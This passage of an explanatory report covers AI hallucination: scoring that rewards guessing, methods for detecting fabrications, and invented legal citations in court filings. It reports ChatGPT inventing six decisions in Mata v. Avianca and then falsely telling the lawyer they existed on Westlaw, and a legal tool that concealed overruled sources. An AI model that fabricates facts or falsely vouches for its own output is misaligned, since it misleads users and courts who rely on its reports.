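| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The developer might also reject it for its cost, since it takes three model calls instead of one.

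When the researchers stated the scoring in the prompt, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried. Stating it also helped without the check. At a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of three and nine points, however, all four models scored below zero without the check. They abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

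### How often models guessed in late 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a broader test called *AA-Omniscience*. It began with 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The test measures knowledge stored in the model, which matters even when a product can search. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives the example of a developer who asks about MCP. A model that interprets this as "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol" will search for the wrong thing.

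The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers add to it, wrong answers subtract from it, and abstentions do neither. At the launch in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54.

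The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right, to show how often a model answered wrongly when it should have abstained. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, a hallucination rate of about two-thirds.

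Claude Fable 5.1 is better if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and above that Gemini 4 Carbon is better. A wrong answer from a support bot that can commit its company to a refund probably does much more harm than that.

The hallucination rate is misleading on its own because a model can reach zero by never answering, just as it could get a perfect score for truthfulness on TruthfulQA. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis reported that earlier in 2026 the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, which is tiny by current standards, with only a billion parameters.

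Not every answer marked wrong in such tests is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may be repeating a misconception, and that a strict grader may reject a correct answer because its form is unexpected. A penalty for guessing does little to stop a model from repeating a misconception with high confidence.

### Is some fabrication inevitable?

Two of the four researchers, Kalai and Vempala, had published a proof in 2024 that seems to rule out eliminating fabrication. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* showed that a calibrated model must fabricate some facts whose truth it cannot determine from its training text. Other theorists have proved that a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or miss part of the range of valid ones.

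Kalai and colleagues accept the proof but say it applies only to base models. They describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never fabricates, but it isn't calibrated, because it says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but that a model can abstain from those.

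The reply is sound, but a program that declines almost every question is no use as an assistant. A real model should be judged by how many right answers it gives up to avoid wrong ones. With the consistency check, GPT-5's share of right answers fell by 7 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 30, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 10 and 19. These are good trade-offs for most products, though between 9% and 20% of answers were still wrong across the four models.

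### Would new scoring change the models?

The claim about incentives has less support than the mathematics. Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares the 2025 paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The experiments of 2026 added measurements, but only on models that were already trained. They show that a stated penalty would make a safeguard look worth adopting, but not that training a model under such scoring would make it fabricate less.

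GPT-5-mini complicates the argument, because it declined 63% of SimpleQA's questions and OpenAI released it while the leading benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Developers evidently don't have to wait for new benchmarks to release a model that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that fabrication has fallen substantially since the early models, but they argue that a few special tests cannot outweigh the many that reward a guess, and that a developer who reduces fabrication reports lower headline figures. In its 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported a net score that deducts a point for each wrong answer.

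New scoring can work only if a model has some usable measure of its own confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers encouraging evidence from Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. When given no threshold, Gemma tended to abstain only when its confidence fell below about 39%, which would be the right policy if a wrong answer lost 0.6 points. When the researchers told it to use a higher threshold, it abstained more.

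Customers do not include a scoring rule in their questions, and Kalai and colleagues concede that this makes their tests less realistic. A model might learn to be careful only when the prompt states a penalty. This is a smaller problem for products than for public chatbots, because the developer writes the instructions. The dishwasher company could instruct its bot to answer only when it is more than 90% confident. In early 2026 that would not have been enough, since all four leading models scored below zero at the nine-point penalty, which corresponds to 90% confidence.

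### What users lose when a model abstains

A bot that declined 63% of questions would not keep many customers, even if its caution were justified. For its query assistant, Honeycomb preferred a rough query to none. Kalai and colleagues agree that no single threshold for answering suits every use, noting that a made-up acronym does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but don't quantify the differences.

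A model can also abstain without refusing the whole question. It can ask which product the customer owns, give "sometime in autumn" instead of a date, or leave out a detail it is unsure of. The manuals bot could have given the advice about the filter and left out the five seconds. Search reduces the need to abstain, but the model has the same incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful, and legal research tools have fabricated information even with sources to draw on. For simplicity, Kalai and colleagues used only three grades (right, wrong and "I don't know"), which give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail.

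## Detecting and correcting fabrications: Oxford's 2026 re-test of 14 methods

The consistency check that OpenAI's researchers tried left many wrong answers in place, most of them presumably errors the model made both times. Whether a developer can do better depends on whether the model lacks the fact or can give the right answer when the question is worded differently. In October 2026, Hazel Kim of the University of Oxford and colleagues published a way to distinguish these cases in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, and used it to re-test 14 methods for detecting or correcting fabrications.

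### Asking the same question 450 ways

The researchers took a question that the model had answered wrongly and asked it again in 450 ways. They combined 30 equivalent wordings, three instructions that each demanded a short answer, and five decoding settings, which control how the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

If any combination produces the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from psychology. Many people who know the story of Noah still answer "two" when someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If no combination produces the right answer and the model never voices doubt, the error is a confabulation. If the model never answers correctly but says at least once that it doesn't know, the case counts as expressed uncertainty, which the researchers do not regard as a fabrication.

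Suppose that the lighthouse at Cape Marrow, an invented place, opened in 1881, and that three models answer as follows:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what year did the Cape Marrow lighthouse open? (original) | 1874 | 1874 | 1874 |
| When did the lighthouse at Cape Marrow open? | 1874 | 1869 | 1874 |
| The Cape Marrow lighthouse opened in which year? | 1881 | 1874 | I don't know |
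| Label | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |

A user who asked only the original question would get the same wrong answer from all three.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, it means a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between attempts, the narrower sense given earlier. In their example, a model names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. In the Oxford test, this counts as a semantic illusion because the right answer sometimes appears. Yarin Gal co-authored both definitions. Below, the word has its Oxford meaning.

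The labels depend on which wordings the researchers try. Trying another wording can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit. Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten wordings, which gave labels that agreed well with those from all 30.

The team checked that the new wordings contained no hints, but a model could still guess the right answer by luck. A model that picked birthdays at random would have a 71% chance of hitting the right date at least once in 450 independent attempts, and the test would count that as knowledge. With ten attempts, the chance would be about 3%. The true risk with 450 attempts is probably lower than 71%, because similar prompts tend to get similar answers and so real attempts are not independent.

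### Comparing several answers

SelfCheckGPT, one of the 14 methods, relies on the idea that a model tends to repeat facts it knows, whereas invented details vary. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. Human checkers found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then generated 20 more passages on each subject and asked a model whether each one supported each original sentence. A sentence's score is the share of "no" answers.

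Averaged over a passage, these scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the human ratings, compared with 0.58 at best for GPT-3's own token probabilities. But the method takes a lot of computation. Checking a typical passage of eight sentences meant generating 20 extra passages and asking 160 yes-or-no questions. Four extra passages did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.76. Checking the sentences against the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, instead of extra passages, gave a higher correlation of 0.86.

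Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, was not among the 14 but belongs to the same family. It measures how far the answers differ in meaning, in three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness. For the lighthouse, the five answers might be "1874", "It opened in 1874", "The lighthouse opened in 1874", "1869" and "In 1881".
2. **Group.** A language model judges whether two answers imply each other, given the question. The first three answers form one group, and the other two form a group each.
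3. **Calculate.** If p is the share of answers in a group, the entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all groups.

The groups here have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

Five answers with the same meaning would give an entropy of 0, and five with different meanings would give 1.61. Without the grouping step, the software would treat the five texts above as five different answers and overstate the uncertainty. The full method weights each answer by its probability. This simpler version only counts answers, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities, and it performs about as well. A developer can have the system decline to answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

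Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Semantic entropy, with ten answers per question, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for a version without grouping. The grouping sometimes goes wrong. In one case, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, so the method flagged a correct answer.

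If all five answers had been "1874", the entropy would have been 0 and the wrong answer would have looked certain. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with consistent mistakes. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these errors "stubborn" and describes reliance on disagreement between answers as an inherent limit of such methods.

### Asking the model how sure it is

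Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage takes less computation, but Kim and colleagues found that models from several families consistently gave high figures for wrong answers, and figures near zero only when they declined to answer. The researchers therefore learned little from the percentage that they could not already tell from the words of the answer.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, likewise found them overconfident on average. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy most on hard tasks, where a warning would be most useful, and fell below it on the easiest. More encouragingly, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that two leading models scored better than the human tester on its multiple-choice questions, using a measure that compares stated confidence with results. But newer models were not always better than older ones, so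 a developer who switches models can't assume that "90% sure" means the same thing.

### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes internally for each token on the way to its next prediction. A probe is a small classifier that uses them to estimate whether a statement is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model was still writing. They collected long answers from several models and had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web to label each name or date as supported or not. In its simplest form the probe then learns a weight for each activation, so that

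probability of fabrication = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the token's list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. The probe adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations it uses. A human checker agreed with only 84% of a sample of 50 labels.

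Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's activations mainly show whether it is recalling something it has learned, which may be a false association, so a probe may not be detecting truth. They compared two kinds of error. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston may invent Portland as her birthplace. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. On Llama 3 8B, detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the first kind of error but only 0.48 to 0.69 on the second. The second kind occurred mostly with well-known subjects, which customers may ask about most.

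Probes also require access to activations, which companies that sell models through an API generally do not provide. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by running the finished answer through a separate open model, once with the retrieved documents and once without. The open model's activations should differ more between the two runs for words based on the documents than for invented words.

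### What the re-test found

The remaining methods try to prevent or correct errors. Some change how the model produces its answer. For example, one compares signals from different layers of the network as the model writes, and another uses internal signals to choose between candidate answers. Others add outside knowledge, such as evidence passed from a large model to a small one.

Kim and colleagues tested the 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, both small models by late-2026 standards. The models answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA with no documents to consult. With ten wordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the team added a fourth instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the confabulations,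 the model could express uncertainty but did so only when invited to.

Seven of the methods detect errors by estimating the model's uncertainty. The table gives their average results, with labels from before and after the team added the invitation:

| Measure | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, with invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |
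| Corrected, no invitation | 4% | 30% | 0% |
| Corrected, with invitation | 2% | 30% | 0% |

The difference in correction is large and held for both models and every number of wordings. Of the 14 methods, only those that added outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the confabulations they flagged, and those corrected only about 20%. The researchers suspect that correction depends on whether the added text contains the specific fact the model lacks.

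The evidence on detection is weaker. Miss rates varied widely among the seven methods, with a standard deviation between 21 and 34 percentage points, so the 14-point gap between confabulations and semantic illusions may be due to chance. The 50% figure also comes from the few confabulations that remained after the invitation.

Detectors gave their highest suspicion scores to expressed uncertainty, averaging 0.61 out of 1 before the invitation, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. The researchers count this as a failure, because a model that says it is unsure has already warned the user. But they label the question, not the individual answer, so the user may have seen no warning. In the lighthouse example, model C confidently answered "1874" to the original question and admitted doubt only later, so a detector would be correct to flag the first answer. Most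 cases in this category after the invitation must be of this kind, since only 2% of errors fell into it without the invitation. The result does show that detectors respond to uncertainty, and that an overall score can hide how poorly they do on errors where the model shows no doubt.

Activations were the best signal for detecting confabulations, and doubt expressed in words was the worst. Methods that compared several answers corrected the most semantic illusions. These comparisons are between groups of two to four methods, and some methods belong to more than one group. They also leave open the problem that Cheang and colleagues found. A model that repeats an error under every wording may lack the fact or may have learned a false association. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes detected fabrications, but adjusting the model's activations accordingly did not correct them.

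### What earlier studies had counted

Studies usually reported results as an overall score. Kim and colleagues examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% included any factual error, and the rest used the term for text that departed from a source or contradicted itself. 23% distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating uncertainty.

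The team also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers before telling them about its own categories. In this small sample, all but one said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. Nineteen named the availability of knowledge (whether a model lacks a fact or misapplies it) as one of the most important distinctions.

### When to retry and when to add a source

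A developer can run the Oxford test on a product's own mistakes. It takes a set of questions with known answers and about ten wordings of each question the model got wrong. Kim and colleagues advise doing this before building a search system, since a better prompt may be enough. In their audit, most of the papers that concluded a model needed outside knowledge did not include a test with reworded questions.

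Retrying with a reworded question helps less than the term "semantic illusion" suggests. For the typical question in this category, 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer on Gemma and 13% on Llama, so a single retry would usually fail and a majority vote would usually choose a wrong answer. Retries can show that the answers disagree, which is a reason to abstain or look the answer up. During testing, a developer who knows the right answer can also use retries to find a wording or instruction that produces it more often.

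If a model has never learned how long to hold the start button on a D310 dishwasher, it needs a source, because rewording the question will at best produce a lucky guess. The manual would supply the answer, provided the search finds the right page and the model keeps to it. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) analysed data in which six older models answered questions from supplied passages. The share of answers with fabricated content ranged from 4% for GPT-4 to 51% for the smallest Llama 2.

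The company can then compare each answer with the retrieved page. The method in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) checks each name and number separately, because models can invent them even when the passage contains the right ones. This check should catch the five seconds that the manuals bot invented, because the figure appears nowhere on the page. It would still miss the bot's advice to clean the filter, because that advice matches the retrieved page, which is for the wrong machine.

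Checking only whether an answer resembles the passages is riskier. Shen found that GPT-4's fabricated answers scored slightly higher on this measure than its sound ones, while the reverse was true for the Llama 2 models. One partly invented answer, about cleaning under a laptop's keys, got a perfect score because its wording closely followed the passages. A detector that works on one model can therefore mislead on another, so the dishwasher company would have to retest it whenever it changed models. The Oxford results may also not apply to support replies, which are longer than quiz answers and may mix true and false statements.

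## Legal research tools: invented cases and retrieval that still errs

A customer can check an answer from the manuals bot against one page of one manual. A legal answer may depend on decisions from several courts, some of which later courts have overruled, and the lawyer has to cite those decisions so that a judge can look them up. The opposing side will look them up too, which is one reason so many fabrications in court filings are well documented.

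### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year limit for such claims under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Castel (2023), the federal judge in the case, wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that Schwartz's firm did not subscribe to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two dominant legal databases, and that the service it did use gave him limited access to federal cases. He used ChatGPT instead, assuming it was "like a super search engine".

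Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing, and it did so without citing any cases. He then told it to "provide case law in support", to "show me specific holdings in federal cases" and to "show me more cases". In Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz did not ask in any of these prompts whether such cases existed.

ChatGPT invented six decisions that Schwartz used. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named real judges and had a docket number and a page reference. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese, became a complaint by an Anish Varghese whom the airline had denied boarding, and relied on other cases that did not exist. Another invented decision cited itself as a precedent. American case citations follow a fixed pattern that a model can easily learn, but the volume and page of any one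 case are arbitrary facts of the kind that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong.

Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was on Westlaw and LexisNexis, and that the other cases were real too. Schwartz first told the court that these answers had misled him, and later that they had confirmed his suspicions. They were worthless as a check because ChatGPT did not search the law reports, either when it generated the cases or when it was asked about them.

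Avianca's lawyers reported on 15 March 2023 that they could not find the cases. Schwartz had also searched for *Varghese* without finding it, but he and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the brief, did not admit the use of ChatGPT until 25 May. On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge to whom ChatGPT had attributed an invented decision. He found that they had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if they had admitted what they had done in March. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

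### More than 2,300 decisions

*Mata* became the best-known case of its kind, but eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) cites a ruling from eight days earlier about a plaintiff who had no lawyer. Both are in a public database that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in spring 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts.

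The database had 116 cases from 12 countries on 25 May 2025, according to Willison (2025). Charlotin listed 912 in late January 2026, and *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gave a count of 1,545 on 4 June. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 2,184 in the update of 10 October. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November.

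Charlotin counts court decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. Many of the courts only issued a warning, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, Vaquill counted 885 that concerned people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. Only 116 of the 587 recorded a professional sanction. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

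For most of those 587 entries, the database doesn't name the tool that produced the error. ChatGPT is named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers. These numbers can't show which tool is safer, because there is no count of how many filings lawyers prepared with each.

The database also misses every false citation that the court did not notice or did not mention. In one Kansas case, *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any fabrications. Charlotin ran the brief through Pelaikan, a reference checker he developed, and found at least two. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a separate British list, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026.

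The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, and told Robert that there were not "that many cases, all things considered". The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its decisions were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. More late additions will raise the recent figures. The count is also more likely to include invented cases, which judges can spot most easily, than false descriptions of real cases, which take longer to find.

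### What the vendors promised

The obvious way to stop a model from inventing cases is to connect it to a database of real ones. Within a year of *Mata*, the two dominant legal research companies were selling RAG systems. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its Lexis+ AI. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought the startup Casetext for $650 million. Casetext had said that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in Westlaw's new tool "to nearly zero".

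None of them published evidence. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale that first appeared in 2024, put the claims to the test. The team wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the tests, so that it could not later drop questions the tools had answered well. The questions were of four kinds:

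| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A question from a practice bar exam |
| Specific to a court or period | 70 | Whether one appeals court requires employers to help disabled staff who have difficulty commuting |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by blocking sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote a particular opinion |

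The researchers entered each question into Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. The last two are Thomson Reuters products, and Ask Practical Law AI searches only guides written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents, and told it to cite cases and avoid hedging. They graded the answers by hand.

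They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Their example is the question of whether the American constitution protects same-sex marriage. Answering "yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. Answering "yes" and citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is a hallucination even though the answer is right. A refusal or a "yes" with no citation is incomplete.

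This definition is stricter than the vendors'. LexisNexis's promise covered only the links, so a link to *Miranda* satisfies it by opening a real case. Magesh and colleagues objected that by this standard a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still be "hallucination-free".

### Results from spring 2024

The last column below follows from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations.

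| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mostly because it declined to answer many questions that its guides did not cover. Direct answers from it and from Westlaw's tool were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, so connecting the model to one of the largest legal databases in the world had improved its answers less than the advertising suggested. Lexis+ AI did better than the other two tools, even when only direct answers were counted.

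Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a single false statement, so longer answers had more chances to fail. A lawyer who needs only one point from a long answer may find it more useful than its grade implies, but has more to check.

The tools handled questions with false premises well. When asked for a case showing that a government can violate the right to due process through mere negligence, Lexis+ AI responded that negligence is not enough and cited supporting cases. The tools did worse on the questions most like lawyers' everyday work.

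Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, because those are the ones lawyers research, and they say their percentages do not estimate the rate across all queries. The grading was fairly consistent. A fourth person who regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades agreed with 85% of them.

### Where a legal RAG system goes wrong

Each tool showed which documents it had retrieved, so the researchers could often tell at which step an answer had failed.

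Sometimes the search found the wrong text. The "moral wrong doctrine" concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts when they did something immoral. Asked to define it, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which sounds similar and is unrelated. Asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by another judge. The researchers suspect that the embeddings matched because the case mentioned judges often and had a plaintiff named William Luther. (One embedding per document has limits that produce such matches even in much simpler collections.)

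Other searches failed because deciding what to search for required legal reasoning. One exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a suit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved guides to motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A law student would have recognized that the question was about negligence, though the word may not have appeared in it.

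A passage can also be on the right subject but have no authority. Lexis+ AI described a rule on car searches from the California case *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, which overruled *Arturo D.* Asked about a deadline in bankruptcy court, the same tool cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The manuals bot made this kind of mistake when it answered a D310 owner from the D300 page. A manual has its model number on the cover, but the text of *Arturo D.*, a 2002 decision, can't show that *Lopez* overruled it in 2019, so the system needs that information from another source.

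In the third kind of failure, the model has a suitable source but misreports it. One answer from Westlaw's tool stated that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life. According to the source passage, the defendant, Linden, had announced that it would recognise those rights. Other answers from the tool stated the opposite of what the US Supreme Court had decided, and that Nebraska's highest court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which no state court can do.

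A working citation makes these errors harder to notice. A reader who clicks on *Bragg* finds a real case about the right game, containing almost the same words as the answer. Software that checks names and numbers against the source would accept the sentence, and so would software that measures how closely the answer resembles the source. To catch the mistake, a person or model has to identify who is speaking in the passage.

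Occasionally the text had no source at all. Westlaw's tool, for example, quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. It also repeatedly stated rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the statement first and then withheld any citation that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, withholding the citation removed the reader's best chance of discovering that the rule came from an overruled case.

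The tools differed in what went wrong most often. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations to which a cause contributed, and one answer can have several causes:

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
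| Model deferred to the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw needed a model that interpreted the retrieved passages more accurately. The researchers describe these causes only as likely, since they could not see exactly which passages each model received.

### Objections and newer products

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI instead of the company's main product, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because the company had refused three requests for access to it. Thomson Reuters granted access after the results came out. An update at the end of May added the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as the other two.

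LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said that its own tests, which it did not publish, showed a lower rate. This is quite possible, since its customers' questions may be easier than the study's. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool and wrote that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection."

A better objection is that the study is old. The researchers ran their last questions in May 2024, and noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study. LexisNexis released a successor, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The LLRX article concludes that the study does not appear to apply to current products. Others still cite its figures in the present tense. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for example, says that legal RAG systems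 do hallucinate, "at rates of 17%-33%". That range comes from three products as they were in spring 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, and the current rate could well be much lower.

In 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, tested models on writing whole briefs with real case law. Hicks (2026) summarises the results in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records. Even the strongest models, though they cited real cases, sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, gave up points the client did not need to concede or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. These results can't be compared with the 17% and 33% figures, because the models had to write arguments instead of answering questions.

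### United States v. Farris

On 3 April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on a brief that a lawyer named Howe had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Howe apparently used the tool after August 2025, so it was a recent commercial product and not one of those in the Stanford study. All the cases in the brief were real, but some of the quotations were made up, and the brief misrepresented the law.

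Howe had left the checking to his staff. The court held that this fell short of his duty as the responsible lawyer, and that citing real cases did "not absolve him". Vaquill reports that the judges also said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

*Farris* shows that such errors can still get from a current legal product into a court filing. How often this happens cannot be determined from one case, and the tool could still be very reliable, since the number of good briefs produced with it is unknown. It is also unclear at which step the quotations went wrong.

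Courts do not always blame the lawyer. In January 2026 a federal court in California considered a non-existent case cited in *Gharavi v. Google*. According to Charlotin's entry, the citation came from Bloomberg Law, another commercial service. The judge found the mistake inadvertent and refused to impose sanctions.

### Checking citations

A person or a program can check whether a cited case exists, whether it is still good law, and whether it supports the point it is cited for. Each check needs a different method.

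Free Law Project's free Citation Lookup lets anyone check whether a cited case exists, one citation at a time. Developers can use a related service to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file. Either would have shown in seconds that *Varghese* was invented. To find out whether a later court has overturned a decision, lawyers use a citator, a database that tracks how courts have treated each case. Established citators come with paid subscriptions. Free Law Project is building a free one and testing it against examples labelled with the help of more than 80 volunteer legal experts.

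Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case" as the last check. Lawyers under pressure are tempted to do less. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, pointed out invented quotations in the other side's brief. The lawyer responsible filed a correction the next day. According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The lawyer chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI, and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself.

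Courts have tried several ways to make lawyers check their filings. By May 2024 more than 25 federal judges had told lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring a certificate about AI with every filing but decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. The firm's two lawyers each paid $2,500 and lost the right to practise before the court for six months. One American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This wording has the advantage of applying whatever tool the filer used, if any.

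### What checking costs

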